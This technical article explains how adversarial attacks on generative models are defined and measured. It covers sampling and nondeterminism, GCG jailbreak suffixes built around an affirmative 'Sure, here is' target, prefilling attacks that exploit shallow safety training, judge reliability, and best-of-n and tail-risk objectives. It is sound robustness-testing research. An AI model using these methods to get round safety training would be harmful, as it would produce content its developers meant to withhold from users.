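# Attacking generative models with random outputs: objectives defined over the output distribution

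## How generators produce random outputs, and what an attack on them changes

A generative model, or generator, is a program that has learned from examples to produce new text, images or other data in response to an input, usually a written prompt. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, generate text, while Stable Diffusion generates images. An adversarial attack on a generator is a deliberate change to the input that makes the model fail. The model may leave out something the prompt asked for, or comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. People who build and test these models run attacks to learn how robust a model is before malicious users do.

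Researchers developed the basic attack methods on classifiers, which give each input a single label. A generator can usually return different outputs for the same input, such as two different pictures for the same prompt. The natural description of a generator is therefore a conditional probability distribution, p(y|x), which gives the probability of every possible output y when the input is x. This is the model's output distribution for x, and one output drawn at random from it is a sample.

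In an invented example, a tester draws 100 images from a prompt that asks for a red ball on green grass, and the ball appears in 93 of them. The tester then swaps two letters in the word "red" and draws another 100 images, and the ball appears in only 40. The prompt and typo are much like those used in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The ball clearly appears less often in the second batch, but no single image shows this change, because the 40 images that still have the ball could pass for images from the correct prompt.

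### Text: one random token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The decoder, the part of the program that picks tokens, draws one at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The network then scores the vocabulary again. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it.

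In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example in which a customer-service program chooses among four tokens, each naming an action. The tokens' scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the top action (look up the order) has probability 0.637 and the bottom one (deny the request) has 0.019. These probabilities become 0.869 and 0.001 at temperature 0.5, and 0.453 and 0.079 at temperature 2. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 therefore increases the bottom action's frequency from about one draw in a thousand to one in thirteen, although the network and its scores stay the same. Some decoders also discard the least likely tokens before drawing. Because p(y|x) depends on both the model and its decoding settings, a robustness figure measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

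A generator's output distribution is too large to write out in full, so a tester learns about it by sampling. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible 20-token continuations for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness by picking the most probable token at every step. Operators usually get this by setting the temperature to zero, which the formula doesn't allow and most software treats as a special case. The result is one output per prompt, which may be neither the model's typical answer nor its most likely one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and that ten equally likely endings can follow A but only one can follow B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.06, while the text that starts with B has probability 0.4.

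Fixing the seed is another way to get a repeatable output. The "random" draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same stream of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the model, prompt, settings and numerical conditions also stay the same, the same seed yields the same text. The output distribution is unchanged, and the tester sees the same sample from it each time.

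In practice, even greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a token's score, and the server changed that order according to how many requests it was handling at once. When two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference can change which one is chosen. Once the team kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

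Fixing the seed does not prevent this, because the seed controls only how tokens are drawn and the rounding happens earlier. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) makes this point for greedy decoding in general. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a later case, in which a smaller Qwen model's greedy answer changed at token 58 when the prompt ran in a batch of eight copies but stayed the same in three other batches. This single prompt shows that the change can happen, but not how often. Still, a tester who reports a greedy result should record how the model was running.

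### Images: noise, gradually removed

Most current attacks on image generators concern diffusion models. In training, a diffusion model sees images with noise added to them and learns to predict the noise. To make an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Each step of the procedure that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out has this form:

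y_(k−1) = a_k · y_k − b_k · ε(y_k, k, x) + σ_k · noise

Here y_k is the image with k steps still to go, ε is the network's prediction of the noise in it, and a_k, b_k and σ_k are constants set in advance. The original procedure made images without a prompt. Text-to-image models add a prompt x, which influences the noise prediction at every step. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed version of the image and expands the result at the end (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*).

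Randomness enters in two places, the starting picture and the last term of the formula. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and added fresh noise at all but the final one, so each image took 1,000 random draws, including the starting picture, and each draw was the size of a whole picture. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) showed that the same trained network also works with σ_k set to zero, provided the other constants change to match. Without the fresh noise, the finished image depends only on the prompt and the starting noise. One can then ask which starting noise produced a given image, which is the problem *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) addresses.

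The starting noise in this second procedure is still random, so a user who runs it twice on the same input gets two different images, and p(y|x) is still a spread-out distribution. Fixing the noise selects the image that noise leads to, which is not necessarily the most probable one. People often call the procedure deterministic, which can lead readers to confuse it with greedy decoding.

Fixed seeds are still useful in the red ball example. If the tester used the same 100 seeds before and after the typo, each original image can be compared with the one made from the same seed after the typo. The typo must have removed the ball from between 53 and 60 of the images, and the comparison shows which ones. Two unrelated batches would give only the totals.

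### The classical attack on a classifier

The older kind of attack has a crisp statement. Let f be a classifier, x an image that it labels correctly, and t some wrong label. The attacker looks for

the smallest change d such that f(x + d) = t,

with the extra condition that x + d is still a valid image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the problem this way and found that changes too small to notice were often enough. This is a targeted attack, because the attacker names the label. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do.

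The condition f(x + d) = t is hard to optimise directly, because a label either changes or doesn't. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced it with a smooth loss that drops to zero or below exactly when the label becomes t, and then minimised the size of the change plus a multiple of that loss. Of the seven losses they tried, the best gave changes about three times smaller than the worst, which was the one earlier papers had mostly recommended. The choice of loss also matters when judging a defence, because an attack may fail only because it is weak. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image tried.

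A successful attack, by contrast, is easy to check by running the classifier once on x + d and reading the label. Anyone with the image and the model will get the same label, unless the top two scores are so close that rounding could change which is higher. Carlini and Wagner rounded their altered images to whole pixel values, as a real image file would require, before counting a success. The "success probability" in their tables is the share of test images for which the attack found a working change. It doesn't measure how often one altered image succeeds over many runs, which would have been pointless to test.

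A classifier of this kind computes a probability for every label and reports the most probable one, which is greedy decoding with an output one token long. One run is therefore enough to test an altered image. If the classifier instead drew its label at random from those probabilities, an altered image that gave t a probability of 0.51 would pass the classical test on about half of all runs, so one run would no longer settle whether the attack worked. Generators normally do draw their outputs at random.

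### What the attacker may change and see

All the attacks here are test-time attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input to a trained model and leaves its parameters as they are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) calls the classifier version "test-time evasion attacks". In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training so that a hidden trigger later produces a chosen result. Truong, Dang and Le (2024) treat backdoor attacks separately in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*.

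An attack also needs a rule for which inputs are allowed. Without one, the attacker could replace the red-ball prompt with a request for a blue car and count the missing ball as a success. For images, the rule usually limits the distance from the original, measured by the number of pixels changed, the overall change to the image, or the largest change to any one pixel. Text has no equally natural distance. Zhang and colleagues sort changes by size, into edits to characters, words and whole sentences. Gao and colleagues allow only mistakes that a person might plausibly make, such as typos, look-alike characters and sound-alike spellings. Attacks meant to get harmful answers out of a language model tend to have much looser rules, and may add a string of tokens to the prompt or rewrite it entirely. Keeping the prompt looking innocent matters less in these attacks because the request is already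 the attacker's own.

An attack also depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change a loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Carlini and Wagner assumed white-box access and argued that this was realistic because an attacker without it can train a substitute model, attack that, and transfer the result to the original model.

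Black-box attacks need more queries when outputs are random. One query to a classifier reveals the label of an altered image, but one query to a generator reveals only one sample, so it takes several to tell a prompt that shows the ball 93% of the time from one that shows it 40% of the time. White-box access only partly solves this. With a language model, it gives the exact probability of any particular text, but the attacker usually cares about a whole class of texts, far too many to add up their probabilities. Gao and colleagues point out that with diffusion models, the attacker can't write down the distribution and has only a handful of samples.

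### The judge

A classifier outputs a label, which can be compared directly with t, but a picture has to be checked for the property the attack seeks. The judge is the classifier or language model that scores an output for that property. For the red ball, it could be an image classifier that outputs yes or no. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) use a language model that gives each response a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and they count a response as harmful when its score passes a threshold.

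Gao and colleagues score each image's fit to the original prompt with CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in a common space where their similarity is easy to compute. They typically average the scores over 15 images. They use one version of CLIP to search for the typo and another to grade the outcome, because a search can exploit quirks of the model that scores it.

The judge's mistakes change the result. A judge that misses a tenth of all red balls would turn the tester's 93 into about 84 and the 40 into 36. A language-model judge may also give different verdicts on the same output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists such judges among the tools whose users wrongly assume that greedy decoding is repeatable.

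### Did the typo work?

Suppose the tester had followed the classical routine and generated a single image from the misspelled prompt. With probability 0.6, the image has no ball and the tester reports a successful attack. Otherwise, the tester reports that the model is robust. Two testers who each generate one image will contradict each other 48% of the time, even though neither has made a mistake. A missing ball also doesn't prove that the typo had any effect, since 7 of the 100 images from the correct prompt had no ball either.

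Work on language models has mostly avoided the difficulty by evaluating a single response. Beyer and colleagues observe that attack papers usually report success rates from one greedy response per prompt. One run is then more or less enough to check an attack, but users who sample may seldom get the response being checked. Diffusion models have no equivalent of a greedy response, so they can't be evaluated this way.

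The tester therefore has to define a successful attack before counting images. Success could mean that most images lack the ball, which suits a tester who cares about what an ordinary user sees. It could also mean only that an image without the ball eventually appears, which suits a tester for whom a single bad image is a disaster. The misspelled prompt meets both definitions, but the correctly spelled prompt also meets the second, even though nobody has attacked it.

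## When a loss on one chosen output is enough, and when it misleads

Once a tester has settled what counts as success, the obvious thing to optimise is the success probability, the chance that a single sample has the property sought. For an attack that seeks harmful answers, this means adding up the probabilities of all the texts that the judge would call harmful. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write the goal as

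minimise −log Σ p(y|x), summed over all harmful answers y,

and call it the oracle objective. Since the sum has too many terms to compute, most optimisation-based attacks on language models use a single-output loss instead, and the most common one covers only the first few words of the answer.

### The affirmative-response loss

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, chose an opening that agrees to the request, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of what the user asked for. If y* is this opening and its tokens are y*_1 to y*_m, the affirmative-response loss is

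L(x) = −log p(y*|x) = −Σ_i log p(y*_i | x, y*_1, …, y*_(i−1))

It reaches zero when the model is certain to begin with y*. Nothing after the opening enters the formula.

The attack adds a suffix, a short string of tokens, to the end of the request and improves the suffix one token at a time. At each step, it uses gradients to find promising replacements, computes the exact loss for about 500 of them, and keeps the best. This search procedure is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and later attacks have reused it with other losses.

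Zou and colleagues considered targeting a complete harmful answer. This would have optimized the suffix for one text when many others would also have worked, some of them more likely. It would also have tied the suffix to one request, and they wanted a suffix that worked on many. If the target were only the first word, a suffix could make "Sure" likely just by changing the subject. Restating the request in the target opening guards against this.

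The attack works only if a model that starts to comply also continues, which isn't guaranteed. When the model does continue, the loss is an efficient objective, because one pass through the network scores a candidate suffix without generating an answer or running a judge. With a separate suffix for each request, the attack worked on 99 of 100 requests for Vicuna 7B and on 56 of 100 for Llama 2 7B, both open models.

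Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, report a GCG suffix that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, an open model from Google. The model still finished its answer harmlessly, in a tone that came close to mocking the attacker. This single example was picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such endings occur. With the same loss, the same model gave harmful greedy answers to 63% of 200 harmful requests.

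### Consistent and inconsistent losses

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. The Gemma attack lacked a consistent loss. This problem is separate from a loss being hard to optimise, because even an optimiser that always found the best possible value of an inconsistent loss could end up with a failed attack. They broke thirteen published defences for classifiers, and they list the need for a consistent loss among the lessons of five of them.

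Two inputs with invented numbers show how badly the ranking can go wrong:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening | 60% | 5% |
| Harmful share of outputs with the opening | 2% | 50% |
| Harmful share of all other outputs | 1% | 20% |
| Success probability | 1.6% | 21.5% |
| Affirmative-response loss (lower is better) | 0.51 | 3.00 |

The success probabilities come from a weighted average. Write p for the probability of the opening, h for the harmful share of outputs that have it, and k for the harmful share of the rest. Then

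success probability = p·h + (1 − p)·k

For A this is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.016, and for B it is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.215. B is about 13 times as likely to produce a harmful answer, but an attack that minimises the affirmative-response loss would keep A, because the loss depends on p alone. Even if further optimisation raised A's p to 100%, with h unchanged, its success probability would be only 2%. Nearly nine tenths of B's harmful outputs begin in some other way, so they don't affect the loss.

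By the same formula, if h and k are the same for every input the attacker considers, and h is larger than k, then raising p always raises the success probability, so the loss can be trusted. If inputs differ in h or k, an input with a higher p may have a lower success probability. Consistency therefore depends on the model and the allowed inputs as well as on the loss.

According to Geisler and colleagues, trying to maximise the judge's average score over the model's outputs reduces to the affirmative-response loss if the sampler only ever returns the chosen opening and that opening always gets full marks. Their own attack draws some real samples, but they concede that it draws too few for its loss to be strictly consistent either.

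### What changes from classifiers to generators

Attackers of ordinary classifiers have an easier time at almost every step:

| | Deterministic classifier | Random generator |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A chosen label, or any wrong label | A property, such as compliance with a harmful request |
| Acceptable outputs | One label, or a list short enough to go through | Too many texts or images to list |
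| Loss | A function of the label scores that can mark success exactly | Ideally the success probability; in practice often the probability of one chosen text |
| Gradient | Exact, from one pass forwards and backwards | Exact for a chosen text; usually an estimate from samples for the success probability |
| Proof of success | One run and a look at the label | A judge and repeated samples |

For a classifier, the 60% from the Gemma case would have meant that the attack had worked. If a classifier gives label t a probability of 0.6, no other label can have more than 0.4, so the output is t. One of the seven losses that Carlini and Wagner tried therefore falls to zero as soon as the probability of t reaches one half. A label is also a complete output, so nothing generated after it can change the result.

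Even an untargeted attack on a classifier can be reduced to attacks on single targets. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker can run a targeted attack for each wrong label and keep the smallest change to the input. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, they saved time by trying a random 100, which was still a fair approximation of the full list. A generative model has too many possible harmful answers to a request for an attacker to work through them this way.

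The entry on gradients needs a qualification, because the difficulty of using them to attack a language model comes from the input being text and would exist even if the model's output were a single fixed label. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can only swap one token for another. GCG therefore uses gradients to draw up a shortlist and then checks each candidate.

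### Many acceptable outputs, or random ones?

Unlike a classifier, a generator produces random outputs, and many different outputs can count as success. Problems that come from the number of acceptable outputs are easy to attribute to the randomness.

Randomness alone does not make a loss on one chosen output misleading. If exactly one text, y*, counts as success, then the success probability is p(y*|x), and the loss −log p(y*|x) ranks inputs correctly. The attacker can compute this loss exactly from the model's token probabilities, without sampling. Some classifiers are random too, for instance because they apply a random transformation to each image before labelling it. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard way to attack them, which is to average the gradient over several random draws and then run an ordinary attack.

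The affirmative-response loss can mislead even under greedy decoding, where each prompt produces only one answer but many different answers would be acceptable. In the Gemma case, the whole opening had a probability above 60%, so each of its tokens, given the ones before it, must also have had a probability above 60%. Greedy decoding would therefore have produced that opening with certainty, but the answer could still have ended harmlessly.

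Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the affirmative-response loss on 50 harmful requests and four models, using greedy decoding. They sorted the failures into refusals, incomplete answers and "unfaithful" answers, which are off topic, vague or sarcastic. On Gemma 2 9B, only 11% of the answers were successes, even though just 4% were refusals. The rest were incomplete (17%) or unfaithful (68%).

They then doubled the suffix length from 20 to 40 tokens, which generally let the search reach a lower loss. On Llama 2, the oldest model, where most failures had been refusals, the success rate rose from 13% to 26%. The lower loss helped little or not at all on the newer models, where the rate rose from 13% to 16% on Llama 3, barely changed on Llama 3.1, and fell from 11% to just under 10% on Gemma 2.

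A weak search can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues also tried prefilling, which means writing the opening into the model's answer and letting the model continue. This has the same effect as driving the loss to zero. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG because incomplete and unfaithful answers remained common.

The choice of judge can hide all this. Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 answers by hand and found that about 10% of the attacks on Gemma 2 had succeeded, while the rate measured with existing judges was as high as nearly 40%. Those judges never counted a plain refusal as a success, but they often counted incomplete and unfaithful answers. With such a judge, the affirmative-response loss will look more consistent than it is.

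With greedy decoding, the tester doesn't need to draw repeated samples to find out what one input does, apart from rounding effects. Most of the difficulties remain, however: the huge set of acceptable answers, the gap between a response's opening and its ending, the judge's mistakes, and the awkward search over tokens.

In return it brings two problems of its own. Under sampling, the success probability changes gradually as the model's token probabilities change. Under greedy decoding an input either works or doesn't, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. The loss on an exact text also stops being consistent. Suppose the target has 20 tokens, and compare two more invented inputs:

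- Input C gives every token of the target a probability of 0.85. The whole text has a probability of 3.9%, and greedy decoding always produces it.
- Input D gives the first token 0.45, with a rival at 0.55, and each of the other 19 tokens 0.99. The whole text has a probability of 37%, and greedy decoding never produces it.

The loss ranks D above C, which is right for sampling but wrong for greedy decoding. Zhu and colleagues mention a similar earlier finding, in which attacks failed to produce the opening because its first token remained unlikely. The conflict disappears once the whole text has a probability above one half, because each of its tokens must then be the most probable choice.

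### Three cases where one output is enough

A loss on one chosen output is most clearly enough when the attack's goal is that exact output. Zou and colleagues separate this case from the usual one in their two-part benchmark. The first part has 500 harmful strings, 3 to 44 tokens long, and an attack succeeds only if the model reproduces the string exactly. The second has 500 requests, and any reasonable attempt to comply counts as success. On the first part, GCG, which minimizes the loss on the target string, produced the exact string in 88% of attempts on Vicuna 7B and 57% on Llama 2 7B.

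A loss on one chosen output can also be enough when software acts on the model's output. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service example, an attacker who wanted the program to deny a request would need to track only the probability of the token that names that action.

A single-output loss also suffices when nearly all the probability is on one complete output. If that output, y*, counts as success, the success probability is at least p(y*|x). The probability of an opening gives no such lower bound, because an opening isn't a finished answer. When p(y*|x) is 0.95, an objective that included all the other acceptable outputs could add at most five percentage points to the success probability.

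Long answers rarely come close to this. A text of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, so the lower bound is correct but too small to be useful. The argument works for short outputs, such as "yes" or "no", and sometimes for models that run at a low temperature. It seldom applies to image generators, because their outputs vary with the starting noise. A loss that compares those outputs with one chosen picture therefore needs a separate justification.

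The third case is when the opening of a response reliably determines the rest, which the affirmative-response loss depends on. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, help explain why this was often true. They compared the token-by-token predictions of safety-trained chat models and their base models on harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once an attack gets past the point where the refusal would start, the chat model behaves much like a model without safety training.

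The way an answer begins can make the rest of it more or less likely to be harmful. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 harmful instructions, but only 2% when Qi and colleagues forced its answers to begin with a short apology and refusal. They also forced chat models to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer, and the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. These results overstate the support for the affirmative-response loss, because the start of an actual harmful answer gives a model more information about how to continue than a stock phrase of agreement does.

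More recent work suggests that the weakness persists in many models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) covers a wide range of recent open-weight models and describes the same pattern, in which a model refuses a direct request but continues a compliant opening that the attacker supplies. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes current safety training as mostly confined to the first few tokens, but it relies on Qi and colleagues for this claim.

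Training can change this, however. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made it more robust to common attacks. *ShallowDefend* trains the model to assess the request before committing to a decision, and the training has the most effect around that decision. In such a model, a loss on a few agreeable words may miss the part of the answer that matters.

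Before doing much optimisation, a tester can estimate h by prefilling the opening, drawing a batch of completions and having the judge score them. Zhu and colleagues did this with 25 completions per candidate opening to find better ones. Across four models and 50 requests, openings that did well in this test also tended to do well in the finished attacks. The match is imperfect because the finished attack uses a different input, which can change h.

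If h is low, a different loss won't necessarily raise it. Beyer and colleagues tracked the judge's scores while GCG ran against Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the answers fell roughly into refusals, compliant but useless answers, and harmful ones. Optimisation made refusals rarer but didn't make the remaining answers more likely to be highly harmful. They had expected this of the affirmative-response loss, which rewards only compliance. But they saw very similar curves with the attack by Geisler and colleagues, which rewards harmful answers directly, and they can't yet explain why.

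## Choosing which property of the output distribution to attack

An attacker who stops optimising for one chosen opening of the response needs another objective. An output distribution can change in many ways. For example, harmful answers can become more common, the worst answers can become worse, or the answers can become more varied. A distribution-level objective is a numerical function of the whole distribution p(y|x), and the right one depends on what the tester wants to know.

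In the table, s(y) is the judge's score for output y, from 0 to 1, and τ is the score above which an output counts as a success. P is the output distribution for the original input, and P′ is the output distribution for the altered input.

| Objective | Formula | Tester's question |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | E[s(y)] | How bad is the average output that a typical user sees? |
| Probability of an event | p = P(s(y) > τ) | How often does a typical user get a bad output? |
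| Success within n samples | 1 − (1 − p)^n | Will a persistent attacker with n tries get a bad output? |
| Quantile or tail mean | For example, the score that 1% of outputs exceed, or the mean score of the worst 1% | How bad are the rare outputs that a large deployment will produce? |
| Distance from the clean distribution | D(P′, P) | Has the altered input changed the model's behaviour at all? |
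| Entropy | −Σ q log q, with q the probabilities of the possible first tokens | None directly, but more varied outputs may include the rare ones the attacker wants |

### The expected score

Geisler and colleagues define an attack on a generator as a search, among the allowed inputs, for the one that maximises

E[s(y)] = Σ p(y|x) · s(y), summed over all possible outputs y.

The mean judge score weights each answer's score by its probability, so the attacker doesn't have to guess how the model would word a harmful answer. If the judge gives only 0 or 1, this mean is the sum inside the oracle objective of Zhu and colleagues. Geisler and colleagues chose the mean because it is simple to optimise and easy to interpret, and they note that other statistics are possible.

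The expected score has a close connection to the loss on a fixed text. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, show that

∇ log E[s(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇ log p(y|x), where π(y) = p(y|x) · s(y) / E[s(y)]

and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. The right-hand side averages the gradients that would make each particular text more likely. Raising the expected score is therefore like attacking with target texts, except that the targets come from the model's own outputs, weighted by their scores. Suppose one answer has probability 8% and score 0.5, another has probability 1% and score 1, and everything else scores 0. The products are 0.04 and 0.01, so the first answer gets 80% of the weight and the second gets 20%. The affirmative-response loss puts all the weight on one fixed opening. The weights in π shift whenever the input changes, so the equivalence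 holds for one step at a time.

### When a score is a probability

A judge is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities: of the outputs that it scores 0.7, 70% really have the property sought, and so on for every other score. With such a judge the expected score is the success probability, because

E[s(y)] = Σ P(property | y) · p(y|x) = P(property | x).

If half of an input's outputs score 0.2 and the other half 0.6, the mean score is 0.4 and 40% of the outputs have the property, so the tester doesn't need a threshold.

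Many judges grade severity instead. The compliant but useless answers that Beyer and colleagues observed scored roughly 0.3 to 0.5 with the StrongREJECT judge. An input that always produced such answers would have an expected score of about 0.4 but almost no chance of producing a harmful answer. Maximising this judge's mean score would therefore reward useless compliance.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks and four models, and finds that the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. The sample was hard because people labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The judges would do better on all outputs, but the result still matters because the flagged outputs determine the success rate.

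Even a judge that is well calibrated on ordinary outputs can become unreliable when an attack exploits its quirks. The attack by Geisler and colleagues uses a judge's scores to guide its search. Under this attack on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four judges scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Across several attacks, human ratings of harmfulness changed little as the optimisation went on.

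False positives add up over repeated samples. Suppose an input never produces a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the outputs. The chance of at least one flagged output in 50 samples is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. A tester who didn't check the flagged outputs would then report that the attack succeeded within 50 samples.

In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest success rate made many random edits to the request and kept the output judged most harmful. Its rate became the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people confirmed. This correction lowers the rate too much when an attack has collected several flagged outputs for one request, since only one needs to be genuine. Beyer and colleagues allowed for this. Their judge's precision was 59% for greedy answers and 54% for runs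 with only one flagged sample, but their correction lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B at 50 samples only from 65% to 62%. Even that correction may be too small if the judge tends to make the same mistake about many answers to the same request.

### Always mediocre or occasionally terrible

Two invented inputs show how much the choice of objective matters. Input A always scores 0.4. Input B scores 0.9 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The success threshold is 0.5.

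| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Success probability | 0 | 10% |
| Success within 50 samples | 0 | 99.5% |
| Expected best score in 50 samples | 0.4 | 0.895 |
| Mean score of the worst 5% of outputs | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A's mean score is more than four times B's, so an attack that maximised the expected score would discard B. But A never succeeds, while B has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 samples (1 − 0.9^50 = 0.995).

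The threshold alone reverses the ranking, even without the 50 samples. With a single sample, B succeeds 10% of the time and A never does. If the threshold were 0.3, A would succeed every time, and drawing 50 samples would only bring B close to A's success rate. If the scores were calibrated probabilities of harm, A's success probability would be 40% and B's 9%, so the mean would correctly identify the input that is more dangerous to a typical user. The tester therefore has to know what a score of 0.4 means before choosing an objective.

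The expected best score of n samples needs no threshold. Here the ranking depends on n, with A ahead for up to five samples and B ahead from six onwards. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) calls this quantity max@K and describes it as the extension of success within K samples to continuous scores. Beyer and colleagues measure an attack by both the highest score among the samples and the success rate.

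Quantiles and tail means also describe the bad end of the distribution. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives the definitions for an image generator whose outputs have a cost, which an attacker can replace with the judge's score. For a level β, such as 0.95, the quantile is the smallest value v with P(s(y) ≤ v) ≥ β. The tail mean, or conditional value at risk, is

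min over η of { η + E[max(0, s(y) − η)] / (1 − β) }

and the quantile is a value of η that reaches the minimum. In the simplest cases this is just the average of the highest 1 − β of the scores.

For B, the quantile is 0.9 at β = 0.95 but 0 at β = 0.9, because exactly 90% of the outputs score 0. A quantile can miss a serious problem just beyond it, and it doesn't change when the outputs beyond it get worse. The tail mean changes more gradually. It favours B when the tail covers less than 22.5% of the outputs and A when it covers more.

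The tester has to choose a tail size or a number of samples that matches some real use. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) treats training against the worst case as the limit in which the tail's share goes to zero. This limit is useless as an objective for attacking a language model. The softmax gives every token some probability, so unless the decoder discards unlikely tokens, every input can produce every text, and the worst possible output is the same for all inputs. Success within n samples has the same problem as n grows, because any input with a success probability above zero will eventually succeed.

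Another option is to add a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, use the mean plus twice the standard deviation as a quick measure of how much information a model leaks after being trained to forget it. This gives 0.4 for A and 0.63 for B. Its flaw as an attack objective is that it can reward an input for sometimes failing. An input that always scored 0.9 would get 0.9, while one that scored 0.9 half the time and 0 otherwise would get 1.35.

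### The persistent attacker

For one input and one threshold, the probability of at least one success in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that a single sample succeeds. This rises with p, so an attacker who could measure p exactly would choose the same input for one try as for a thousand. Its derivative with respect to p is n(1 − p)^(n−1), which is never negative, so the gradients of the two objectives also point the same way. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about training models on maths and coding problems, where success within k samples is called pass@k.

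The objectives can conflict when averaged over several prompts. Barakat and colleagues use this to explain why training for pass@k can lower the success rate of a single sample. With ten samples, the factor n(1 − p)^(n−1) is about 9 for a prompt with a 1% success probability and only 0.02 for one with 50%. Training for ten samples therefore concentrates on prompts the model rarely solves, and an update that helps those can hurt the others.

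When an attacker wants one suffix for many requests, the best choice can also depend on the number of samples per request. In an invented example with two requests, suffix A has a 90% chance of success on one and no chance on the other, while suffix B has a 30% chance on both. With one sample per request, A is better, with an average success rate of 45% against 30%. With ten samples per request, B is better, because it gets at least one success on 97% of requests on average, against about half for A.

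Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, observed such a reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. Random edits to the request did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM with one attempt per request, but overtook it by 15 attempts. They attribute this to how success probabilities vary between requests, because having many requests with a success probability near zero limits an attack's overall success rate even when n is large. In their setting each attempt can use a new prompt, so n counts attempts by the whole attack, not just samples from one input.

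A success rate therefore means little without its n. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens comparing rates with different n to comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with an old treatment's three-year rate. More patients or test cases would not fix this, because the two rates estimate different things.

### The large deployment

Even without a single persistent attacker, the users of a popular chatbot together draw an enormous number of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, not the near-certainty that the paper's approximation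 suggests.

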